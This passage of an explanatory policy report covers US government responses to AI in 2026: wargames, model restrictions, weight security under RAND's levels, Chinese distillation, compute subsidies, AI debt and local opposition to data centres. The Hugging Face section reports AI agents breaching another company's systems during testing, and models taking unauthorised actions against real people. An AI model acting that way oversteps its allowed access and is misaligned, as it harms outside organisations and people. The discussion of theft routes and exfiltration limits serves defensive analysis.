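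The exercises are limited evidence of how Washington would act. Girven, who described the series for RAND after 52 runs of nine scenarios, says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". The players across the series were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. In Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government staff or leaders, and the rest were analysts. If Two Moonshots had a similar mix, many of its players had thought about AI far more than a typical cabinet member has. The players also faced no voters, donors or lawsuits, and they worked from options the designers had written.

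Every exercise begins with a crisis, so these exercises can't show whether the government would act without one. They are more useful for finding out what officials would wish they had prepared. RAND seems to find the format worthwhile, since its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports having run hundreds of these simulations.

### The shocks of 2026

In April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was better than people at some hacking tasks. It gave the model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. This closely matches the Cairo Review's first trigger, because Anthropic itself said the model was too dangerous to release widely.

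In the following weeks, the Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined its voluntary testing programme, then quickly took the page down. In mid-May, the American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing and discussed AI, and CNAS (2026) reports that they told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The White House withdrew an executive order on new models in late May and issued a slightly different version in June. By then, according to news reports, the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

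The Cairo Review says that AI governance came up in Beijing mainly because of Mythos. The June order also had the NSA's director decide which models it covered, which makes sense if officials were worried about hacking. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already been submitting models for voluntary testing, and the Biden administration had demanded safety-test results in 2023. Mythos probably sped up a policy that was already developing and turned it towards cybersecurity.

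The link is much clearer for the temporary restriction on Fable 5, the public version of a later Mythos model. A specific warning led to the restriction, and Anthropic confirmed that officials had given that warning as their reason. It is less clear whether the restriction was justified, because the government published no evidence and Anthropic said the problem was limited.

**The Hugging Face incident.** During security tests of an unreleased OpenAI model, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had breached another organisation's systems during testing. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its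 July tests, for which it had switched off some of the models' safeguards. A forecaster in 2024 could easily have listed such events as the shock that would transform the government's approach to AI.

On 4 August, the White House met the leading AI companies, and they agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of new models. The president had ordered officials to write the framework in June, and they had spent two months on it, so they probably didn't start it in response to the Hugging Face case. It also doesn't fit that case very well, because officials reportedly asked for models that were nearly ready to launch, and the model involved was still inside the company. One reported term fits better, since it would limit employees' access to their own company's model during the review. Officials may have added that term because of the incident, but the timing alone doesn't prove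 it.

**The employees' letter.** On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The White House meeting a week later dealt with testing before release, which the letter had not asked for. About seven weeks after the letter, the president called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". The letter can't be shown to have caused any federal action in the weeks after it appeared.

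Einstein's letter did a little better, leading to a committee within ten days of Roosevelt's first briefing. This may be partly because Einstein warned that Germany might get a terrible weapon first, so the obvious response was to start work. The employees wanted help to slow down, which is harder to get from a government that fears losing its lead to China. This suggests that warnings from inside the industry work best when they point to a foreign rival.

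### What holds the government back

The US government has few people who can tell a serious warning from a false one. Egan and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that technical expertise was concentrated in a few companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". They expected companies to share less information voluntarily as the disadvantages of openness grew. In 1941, by contrast, Vannevar Bush could get three scientific reviews of the atomic bomb in about six months.

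This shortage slows the government down, but it can also make officials act abruptly, because they have to depend on whoever brings them a warning, as they reportedly did on Amazon in the Fable 5 case. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House as apparently improvising the decision in that case together. Egan and colleagues recommend writing contingency plans before the next incident. RAND's players similarly wished that someone had planned ahead.

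A shock could also turn the country against AI. Egan and colleagues point out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear energy for decades. After an AI disaster, voters might demand that the government shut down data centres, and a president would struggle to get money for a national project.

Stricter control also has a commercial cost. If the US government can suddenly restrict an American model, foreign customers have a reason to choose a freely downloadable Chinese one, which no American official can switch off. The Cairo Review expects this cost to rise each time the government gains more power over releases.

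Some people close to the president also distrust the companies' motives. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since Nolan found that smaller AI developers feared the August framework would favour the big companies that had taken part in the discussions. But a self-interested warning can still be true, and a government with few experts of its own will struggle to judge whether it is.

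Trump's own statements went back and forth. The Associated Press reported the "hoax" remark on 14 September. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The guardrails remark wasn't entirely new, since Egan and colleagues quote a July 2025 speech in which he said that AI brought "peril" as well as progress and that the rules "have to be smart".

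The administration's actions were more consistent than the president's statements. Trump had ordered the testing framework three months before he called the fears a hoax, and the White House announced its accord with the AI companies about two weeks after that remark.

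## How can the government help AI companies protect their models from theft?

Government officials can warn companies about particular spies, vet company staff and help build sites that foreign intelligence services would struggle to enter. Companies would still decide what to build and sell. By December 2026, the government had mostly offered warnings and advice. Outside estimates at the time suggested that the leading companies could stop criminals from stealing their models, but probably not a determined foreign state.

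### What a thief would want

A thief could take a model's weights or the unpublished methods behind them. The weights are useful immediately. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid that cost and could use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

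The methods may be worth more in the long run, because a thief can use them to build the next model too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND report, cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of secret improvements would cut the requirement to an eighth. A rival that stole them could spend $125 million on computing for a model that would otherwise have cost $1 billion, and the leader would lose the advantage it had gained from two years of research. The thief would still need chips, data and good engineers.

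China would gain only a few months from stealing one model, since its own best models were already close behind, but those months could matter a lot if AI is speeding up AI research. A thief might also get a model that its developer had held back because it was too good at hacking.

Methods are harder to guard than weights, because a leading model's weights fill terabytes, while a valuable method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's main code repository with help from Anthropic's Claude. They started with a flaw in the software that ran OpenAI's discussion forum. Claude failed to write working attack code at first, but succeeded the next day, after Anthropic released a stronger version. Login tokens from the forum also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees, according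 to *Three People and Claude Break into OpenAI's Core Codebase* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's.

The repository held OpenAI's methods but not its weights. *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* (Uko, 2026) reports that the researchers proposed a harmless change to the code to prove they had gained access, and that OpenAI paid them $6,500. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said that the intruders had read only a limited amount. After this and the Hugging Face incident, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work.

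### RAND's five security levels

Companies and reviewers now commonly describe security using a scale from a 2024 RAND report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees, and estimates which attackers could use each one. Each level of the scale describes the protections a company would need against one class of attacker, including everything in the levels below.

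| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Login with more than a password, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, software that makes them hard to copy, monitoring for insider threats |
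| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that keep the weights protected while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, very few trusted suppliers |

The top levels also need several independent layers of defence, so that a thief who breaks through one still faces the others. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. But a company needs to protect every copy of the model, because a thief could steal it from an engineer's laptop even if the data centre were perfectly guarded.

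The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would keep out any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. A first draft of a detailed standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

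### How limits on outgoing data help

The size of a model's weights helps defenders. If a model has one trillion parameters (the numbers set in training) and each takes up one byte, the file is about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The time a thief needs to steal it depends on how fast data can leave the building.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 13 minutes |
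| 100 megabits a second | About 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | About 93 days |

A security team could easily miss a 13-minute transfer, but it has a decent chance of noticing one that lasts three months. At SL4, RAND wants companies to build the limit into hardware, because an attacker who controls the software could switch off a software limit. A thief might compress the file first, which could cut these times by half or more.

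RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting how fast data can leave a company's servers. Some thought the limit would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought it would be ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Its value depends largely on how many people use the model. One megabit a second can carry about 20,000 words of plain text a second, which is plenty for a model that only a company's researchers use. But a service that answers a billion questions a day, in 200 words each, needs more than 100 megabits a second. A thief who disguised the weights as a tenth of that traffic would have them in little more than a week. The limit is therefore most useful for unreleased models, or for a company that can apply it separately to each group of servers.

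### How secure the companies are

Companies reveal too little for outsiders to be sure which level they have reached. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the frontier companies at broadly SL3. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic has said that it is well protected against crime groups and corporate spies, which would also fit SL3. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has recommended about SL4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human help, but that doesn't show that the company has reached SL4.

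There are also reasons to suspect that security is at a lower level in some places. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that some researchers still had weights on their own laptops, which wouldn't meet SL2. The Hacktron break-in showed that three people could reach some of OpenAI's most valuable secrets, though it didn't reach any weights and so wasn't a direct test of RAND's scale. CAISI could help settle the question, but it had stopped publishing its research.

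AI is also making RAND's 2024 scale less reliable. The scale sorts attackers by skill and resources, and AI now gives weak attackers some of the abilities of strong ones. Zhang reports that criminals could buy access to AI-enhanced accounts like the ones Hacktron used for as little as $800. Defences that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 might not stop the same gang now.

### Has China already got in?

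Harris and Harris (2025) concluded in *America's Superintelligence Project* that all the leading American AI companies were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party had got past their security. Their 12-month study at the firm Gladstone AI drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers. They also toured a large AI data centre with some of the former soldiers.

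Company insiders said in an earlier investigation that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. Nearly all of this testimony is anonymous, and the published study has long passages blacked out.

Harris and Harris also cite some public cases. A Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and Chinese state hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' cloud data. These cases show that China tries to steal from American technology companies and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has penetrated every leading AI company or has the weights of any leading model.

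The claim could still be true. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a lack of public evidence is only weak evidence against the claim. But this also means outsiders can't check it, and "almost certainly" is stronger than the published evidence supports.

The study's findings on sabotage have somewhat better support, because the investigators saw the site and questioned its security lead. A former special forces soldier estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of the data centre. The security lead said that repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris valued the facility at $2 billion and reported that simple, cheap additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack. They withheld the details of the method, so readers still have to trust their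 account of it.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without breaking in. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model can gain many of the same abilities at a fraction of the cost, though it doesn't contain the original weights. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the dispute is over foreign companies that distil American models without permission.

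In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of words) from American models since late 2024. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government probably knew. The companies got round a ban on Chinese users by buying access through middlemen known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If one route closed, their software automatically switched to another.

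The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' work, which may be an exaggeration. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that new methods, including distillation, explain at least part of DeepSeek's success. The agencies' timeline is also odd. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain some of this.

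If the accusation is broadly right, it is also relevant to the Gladstone study, because Chinese companies would have less reason to collect billions of tokens through middlemen if they already had the weights. This is only weak evidence against theft, since Chinese spies might have stolen weights without sharing them with private companies.

The agencies recommended that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share their findings with one another and subtly worsen their answers to suspected distillers. Worsening the answers could be effective because the rival might not notice that its training data was bad. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would also get bad answers without knowing it.

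Until the autumn, the companies protected their models mostly on their own. Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, since such edits had helped distillers extract the model's reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the administration had no comprehensive policy on distillation. The administration had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, which would require American firms to get a licence before selling them restricted technology.

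In November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, while American AI companies tightened their defences against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two efforts as together putting pressure on China's developers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that they were delaying models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That forecast concerns access to chips, and nobody has yet shown how much the measures against distillation achieve by themselves.

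The government and AI companies will probably never stop model theft completely. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a rival can buy records of other people's conversations with a model. The model's developer would see only ordinary customers.

### What only a government can supply

A company can do a lot without government help, such as limiting access to its model weights, hiring experts to attack its own systems and locking down its staff's devices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company with a normal corporate structure could protect its methods from criminals and insiders, but might need the government's help against capable states.

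The government can vet job applicants more thoroughly than a company can. A company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it can't search intelligence files to find out whether the applicant's contacts work for a foreign spy agency. It can dismiss an employee it suspects of spying, but the FBI can get a warrant and trace the people the employee reports to. American agencies also know which foreign hackers are active and what they are after. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some of this intelligence is too secret to share. Agencies could still teach companies the practices they use to protect their own facilities.

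Secure sites take the longest to set up. At the highest level of security, staff would do all sensitive work in isolated buildings, shielded so that nobody outside could pick up stray radio signals from the computers. The specialised construction and official approval can take years, as can getting security clearances for enough staff. If the government acts only after a shock, as it does in most of the forecasts, it will probably be too late to protect the models that caused the alarm.

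Data centres need protection from sabotage as well as theft. Harris and Harris don't think anyone can make them impenetrable. They want security good enough to show who attacked, so that the United States can threaten to retaliate. They also recommend making more components in the United States, because a foreign manufacturer could hide a device for spying or sabotage inside them. A single Taiwanese company makes 70 per cent of the small chips that monitor servers, and these chips keep running even when the server is off.

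Competition makes it hard for companies to do all this voluntarily. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem, even though companies have strong reasons to protect their property. A company that adopted SL5 by itself would slow down, and less careful rivals would overtake it. For this reason, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* recommends SL3 for current models and advises even a safety-minded company against adopting SL5 alone. The government could remove the disadvantage by requiring the same security of every company, or by paying for it.

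By December 2026, the government had done neither on a large scale. The distillation advisory gave companies a specific warning, the June executive order brought the NSA into the review of new models, and the White House accord covered companies' internal controls. These steps are useful but fall far short of the vetting and secure sites that SL5 would need.

### What stronger security would cost

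Strict security slows research because it restricts what researchers can tell one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, where each person learns only what their job requires. At the top level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This limits what a spy could learn, but it also makes it harder for AI researchers to combine ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress.

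The same level also rules out remote work on sensitive methods, restricts travel and may require staff to live on site. Even one level down, researchers would lose AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. The experts whom the RAND team consulted mostly accepted that defending against states required strong, expensive protection, but they disagreed about whether it was worth it.

Vetting could also drive away some of the best researchers. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of the researchers at leading American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and security clearances generally go only to American citizens. Removing foreign staff would reduce one kind of spying risk but also slow the companies down. Some of those who lost their jobs might take what they knew to a Chinese competitor. Vetting people individually and limiting what each can see would lose fewer researchers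 than a ban based on nationality.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe. Outside reviewers at METR could study Anthropic's research because the company gave them access, but at a secure site the government could also refuse it. CSET wants independent researchers to have more access to advanced models, and suggests technical tools for running tests without seeing the company's secrets. It also warns that too much government secrecy could make other countries suspicious. Officials could clear some reviewers to work inside a secure site, but the public would learn only what the government allowed the reviewers to publish.

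## How does the government support the building of computing power at home?

The US government helps companies build computing power mainly by speeding up permits, offering land and making electricity easier to get. The companies pay for almost all the data centres themselves. The government's main financial support is for chip factories, where a tax credit covers 35 per cent of what a company invests. AI companies and their suppliers have also borrowed so much that a crash might force the government to step in with public money, for reasons that have little to do with security.

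### Why compute is scarce and why its location matters

Even a very rich company can't get more compute quickly. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. A large data centre can also wait years for a grid connection. In *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026), Blum calls power "the biggest roadblock" to getting AI infrastructure running. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

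Compute is also easier for a government to control than research, because nobody can secretly move a data centre abroad. Its location determines which government can inspect it, guard it, cut off its power or give its owner orders. An American company that trains a model abroad depends on the host government, whose spies might also be able to reach the model's weights more easily. A government that expects to need more control over AI later therefore has a reason to want the data centres at home now.

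### Grants and tax credits for chip factories

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 to bring more chip manufacturing to the United States. The act set aside $39 billion for manufacturing grants, which the Commerce Department negotiates with each company and pays out as the company meets agreed milestones. It also created a tax credit. Any company that builds a qualifying factory can subtract a share of the cost from its taxes, and the law sets no overall limit. Congress raised the share from 25 to 35 per cent in 2025, so a company that builds a $10 billion factory can now subtract $3.5 billion.

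As of December 2026, a company had to start construction by the end of the year to qualify for the credit. On 19 November, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to extend the deadline by five years. Samsung and TSMC have major plants in those two states, as Park (2026) notes in a Korean report, *Tariff pressure and a push to extend tax credits*. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, wants the credit to last until 2032. He argues that a factory takes years to plan and build, so a long-lasting credit attracts more investment than a generous but short-lived one.

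The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would let the credit expire. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (2026), Michel calls it a data-centre subsidy that few people talk about. The credit goes to chip makers and their equipment suppliers, so it subsidises data centres only indirectly. AI companies benefit if it makes chips cheaper or more plentiful.

The Commerce Department was also still handing out CHIPS research money in 2026, often in exchange for shares:

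- In July, it signed letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million, for work on memory, chip packaging and other technologies. It would get minority stakes without control, according to TMTPost's Chinese report on the seven companies.
- In September, it signed final awards worth up to $775 million with five companies for quantum computing, again with shares attached, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*.
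- In October, four companies got up to $389 million, mainly for chips that manage electric power, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026).
- In November, a company called Diraq got up to $38 million (NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026).

Much of the government's money for building computing power at home has little to do with today's AI. Its ownership stakes in companies matter more than the amounts of money involved, because they combine the second stage, support for computing power, with the fifth, in which the government takes part ownership. The best-known case is Intel, in which the government took a stake in 2025.

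### Land and faster permits

On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the biggest change to federal permitting rules in decades. The House had passed it two days earlier by 249 votes to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour.

The act mainly changes how agencies apply the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires them to study a project's effects and hear from the public before approving it. These reviews often take five years or more. According to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), the new law sets tighter deadlines and exempts projects with only a small federal role. Opponents generally have 150 days to challenge an approval in court. Blum adds that the law makes it harder for a president to cancel permits agencies have already granted.

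The permitting law helps data centres mostly through the power lines and gas pipelines that serve them. These may need many federal permits, even when the data centre itself needs few because a company is building it on private land with its own money. The White House forecasts that the law will bring $1.5 trillion in new energy investment, according to *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026). That money would come from investors, not from the federal budget.

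The government can also offer its own land. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease sites for AI data centres, which companies would pay to build. He attached conditions on security and on assessing the risks of models trained there. Trump replaced that order in July 2025 with one that kept the idea of using federal land and told agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. The Energy Department picked four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

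Biden's conditions show how the government could use land to gain some control. A company that wants a federal site has a reason to accept security rules it would otherwise resist, but only if the site is better than what it can find on the private market.

### Electricity

The federal government can increase the supply of electricity and influence who pays for it. Since May 2025, the Energy Department has used emergency powers to keep some old coal plants running past their planned closing dates. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees power lines between states, to write rules for connecting very large users to the grid more quickly. The permitting law should help more in the long run, because it makes new power lines easier to build.

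The law's supporters disagree about which kind of power should come first. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who helped write it, wanted more renewable energy, which needs long power lines from windy and sunny regions to cities. Trump has shown little interest in that, and many data-centre developers prefer gas. Most environmental groups opposed the law, while the wind and solar industry supported it.

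Congress also wanted data centres to pay for their own power. When a utility builds a plant or a line for a new customer, it often spreads the cost across all its customers' bills. Charging the data centre directly protects the other customers from that cost, but a big new buyer can still push up the market price of electricity.

### Loans, purchases and priority orders

When the government guarantees a loan, it promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. The lender takes less risk and so charges less interest. A guarantee costs the government nothing at first, which makes it politically attractive, but it can become very expensive if many borrowers default at once.

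The Energy Department already lends to power projects that serve AI. In November 2025, it lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years. Trump's July 2025 order called for broader support, telling the Commerce Department to set up financing for large data-centre projects, possibly through loans, guarantees, grants and tax incentives.

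Government purchases also help, because a company with a reliable customer can borrow more easily. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Energy Department also buys supercomputers for its laboratories, some of them for the Genesis Mission. These orders are small for companies of this size, but they give the government some experience running advanced AI.

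Priority orders would matter more in an emergency. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can require a supplier to fill an order for national defence before its other orders. If chips or electrical transformers ran short, officials could have suppliers fill one data centre's orders first. Other buyers would wait longer, because a priority order does little to increase the supply.

### Stargate and the scale of private spending

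Trump announced Stargate, the best-known American data-centre project, at the White House in January 2025, but the project is private and the federal government did not fund it. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi, said they would invest $100 billion immediately and up to $500 billion over four years. Trump offered to help with emergency declarations, especially to get the companies enough electricity.

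Private companies have spent on a scale that makes most federal support look tiny.

| Money | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act manufacturing grants, whole programme | $39 billion | Federal budget |
| The four batches of CHIPS research awards listed above | Up to $2.1 billion | Federal budget |
| Loan to restart the Three Mile Island reactor | $1 billion | Federal loan |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI companies | Up to $0.8 billion | Federal budget |
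| Stargate, over four years | Up to $500 billion planned | Private investors |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 | $720–740 billion | The companies and their lenders |

The last figure comes from the four companies' October forecasts, which Fitzgerald collected. It is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026). Including a fifth company could bring the total to $828 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, 2026). These sums are worldwide and cover more than data centres, including Amazon's warehouses. Even so, the four companies spend as much in about 20 days as the CHIPS Act set aside for all its manufacturing grants.

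The tax credit is harder to compare because it has no fixed budget. Park reports that companies have announced more than $825 billion of chip projects since the CHIPS Act passed. If all of it qualified at 35 per cent, the credit would cost about $289 billion. The real cost will be lower, since some of the spending won't qualify, some plants got the earlier rate and some may never open. The credit is still likely to be the largest federal payment towards compute by a wide margin.

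The US government supports data centres mainly through permits and electricity, and chip factories mainly with money. This limits what it can demand from AI companies, because they use little subsidy that officials could threaten to withdraw. Officials could threaten to hold up permits instead, but the new law weakens that threat by making permits harder to cancel.

The permitting law is weak evidence that the government is preparing for AGI. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a matter of national security because of competition with China. But it also helps oil pipelines and solar farms and costs the government very little, so Washington might well have passed it even without AI.

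### How debt could draw the government in

The companies used to pay for data centres mostly from their profits, but now they also borrow heavily. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than twice the 2025 amount and about 8 per cent of all bonds from financially strong companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). If chip makers and data-centre operators are included, AI borrowing exceeds that of some large rich countries' governments, including Britain's.

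Besides their bonds, these companies have signed long leases, promised to buy equipment and guaranteed other firms' debts. The Bank of England estimates the total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Anthropic's commitments of $895.4 billion equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. It may meet them easily, because its revenue has grown very fast and the payments are spread over many years. But if growth stopped, both Anthropic and the firms that had built data centres for it would be in trouble.

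In its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's chips. Both companies look healthy as long as the investment and purchases continue, but a problem at one quickly affects the other. The Bank said stress in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread.

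Ordinary savers may already bear some of the risk. Dayen (2026) explains in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that private lenders hold many AI-related loans, and that some of the firms that run them also own life insurers. If an insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its policyholders. Other insurers finance these funds, and many states let them recover part of the cost through lower taxes. Taxpayers could therefore cover some AI losses without any politician voting to rescue an AI company.

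A larger crash could leave the government owning part of the AI industry. In the 2008 financial crisis, it took nearly 80 per cent of the insurer AIG and later about 60 per cent of the carmaker General Motors, though neither rescue had anything to do with a new technology. If an AI company failed, officials might ask for shares in return for help. The government would then reach the fifth stage even if no one in Washington was worried about AGI. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt leaves governments less able to respond to shocks, so the US government might have less money to spend than in 2008.

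### Would taxpayers stand behind AI debts?

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's borrowing. After a public outcry, Friar withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that if one leading company failed, others would take its place.

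OpenAI has sought some kinds of government help. Altman said it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, and shortly before Friar's remark it had asked the White House to extend the chip tax credit to data centres and AI servers. A tax credit has a known rate, which makes it different from a promise to cover losses of unknown size. But denials made in good times are weak evidence of what a company or a president would do in a crash. Officials might also rescue the banks and insurers that had lent to AI companies, which would keep Sacks's promise in a narrow sense.

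Writers on the left and the right already oppose an AI bailout. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (2026), Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis urge Democrats to refuse one. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (2026), published by the conservative outlet Blaze Media, compares a possible bailout to the bank bailouts that helped create the Tea Party movement. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (2026), Kyrylenko objects that public ownership would concentrate more power in Washington.

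Some critics think the government has already begun to bail out AI companies. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (2026), Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer distinguish overt bailouts, such as cash or a guarantee, from covert ones, which help struggling firms through looser rules or tax relief. They consider the permitting law a covert bailout, though they concede that it doesn't explicitly promise taxpayers' money. They also note that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, exempted some data-centre bonds from important rules in the summer of 2026.

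The permitting law is a poor example of a bailout because it helps many industries that aren't in trouble and makes data centres pay for their power. The bond exemption is more worrying because it makes risky debt easier to package and sell. More investors would then lose money in a crash and ask the government for help.

Political support can also move markets without any government spending. In November 2026, Nvidia's board brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive after eleven days, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government". The share price rose 31 per cent in a day, according to *AI's First Bailout* (Vighi, 2026). "Bailout" is too strong a word, since helping an executive return is very different from paying a company's debts. But investors may conclude that the government won't let the most important AI companies fail, and so lend to them more freely.

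### Local resistance

Voters have been much less welcoming than Congress. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). They chose to limit data centres in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require extra review of some developments. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), five places banned data centres completely and twelve passed partial bans. Eleven of these 17 bans were in Ohio.

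The main complaints were about electricity bills, pollution, land use and the loss of local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz 2026) and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney 2026). Mahoney adds that Black environmental organisers had been fighting such projects for years. The 41 places aren't a fair sample of the country, because people usually organise a vote where a project has already annoyed them. Still, 40 out of 41 is a remarkable result, especially across places as different as California and Kansas.

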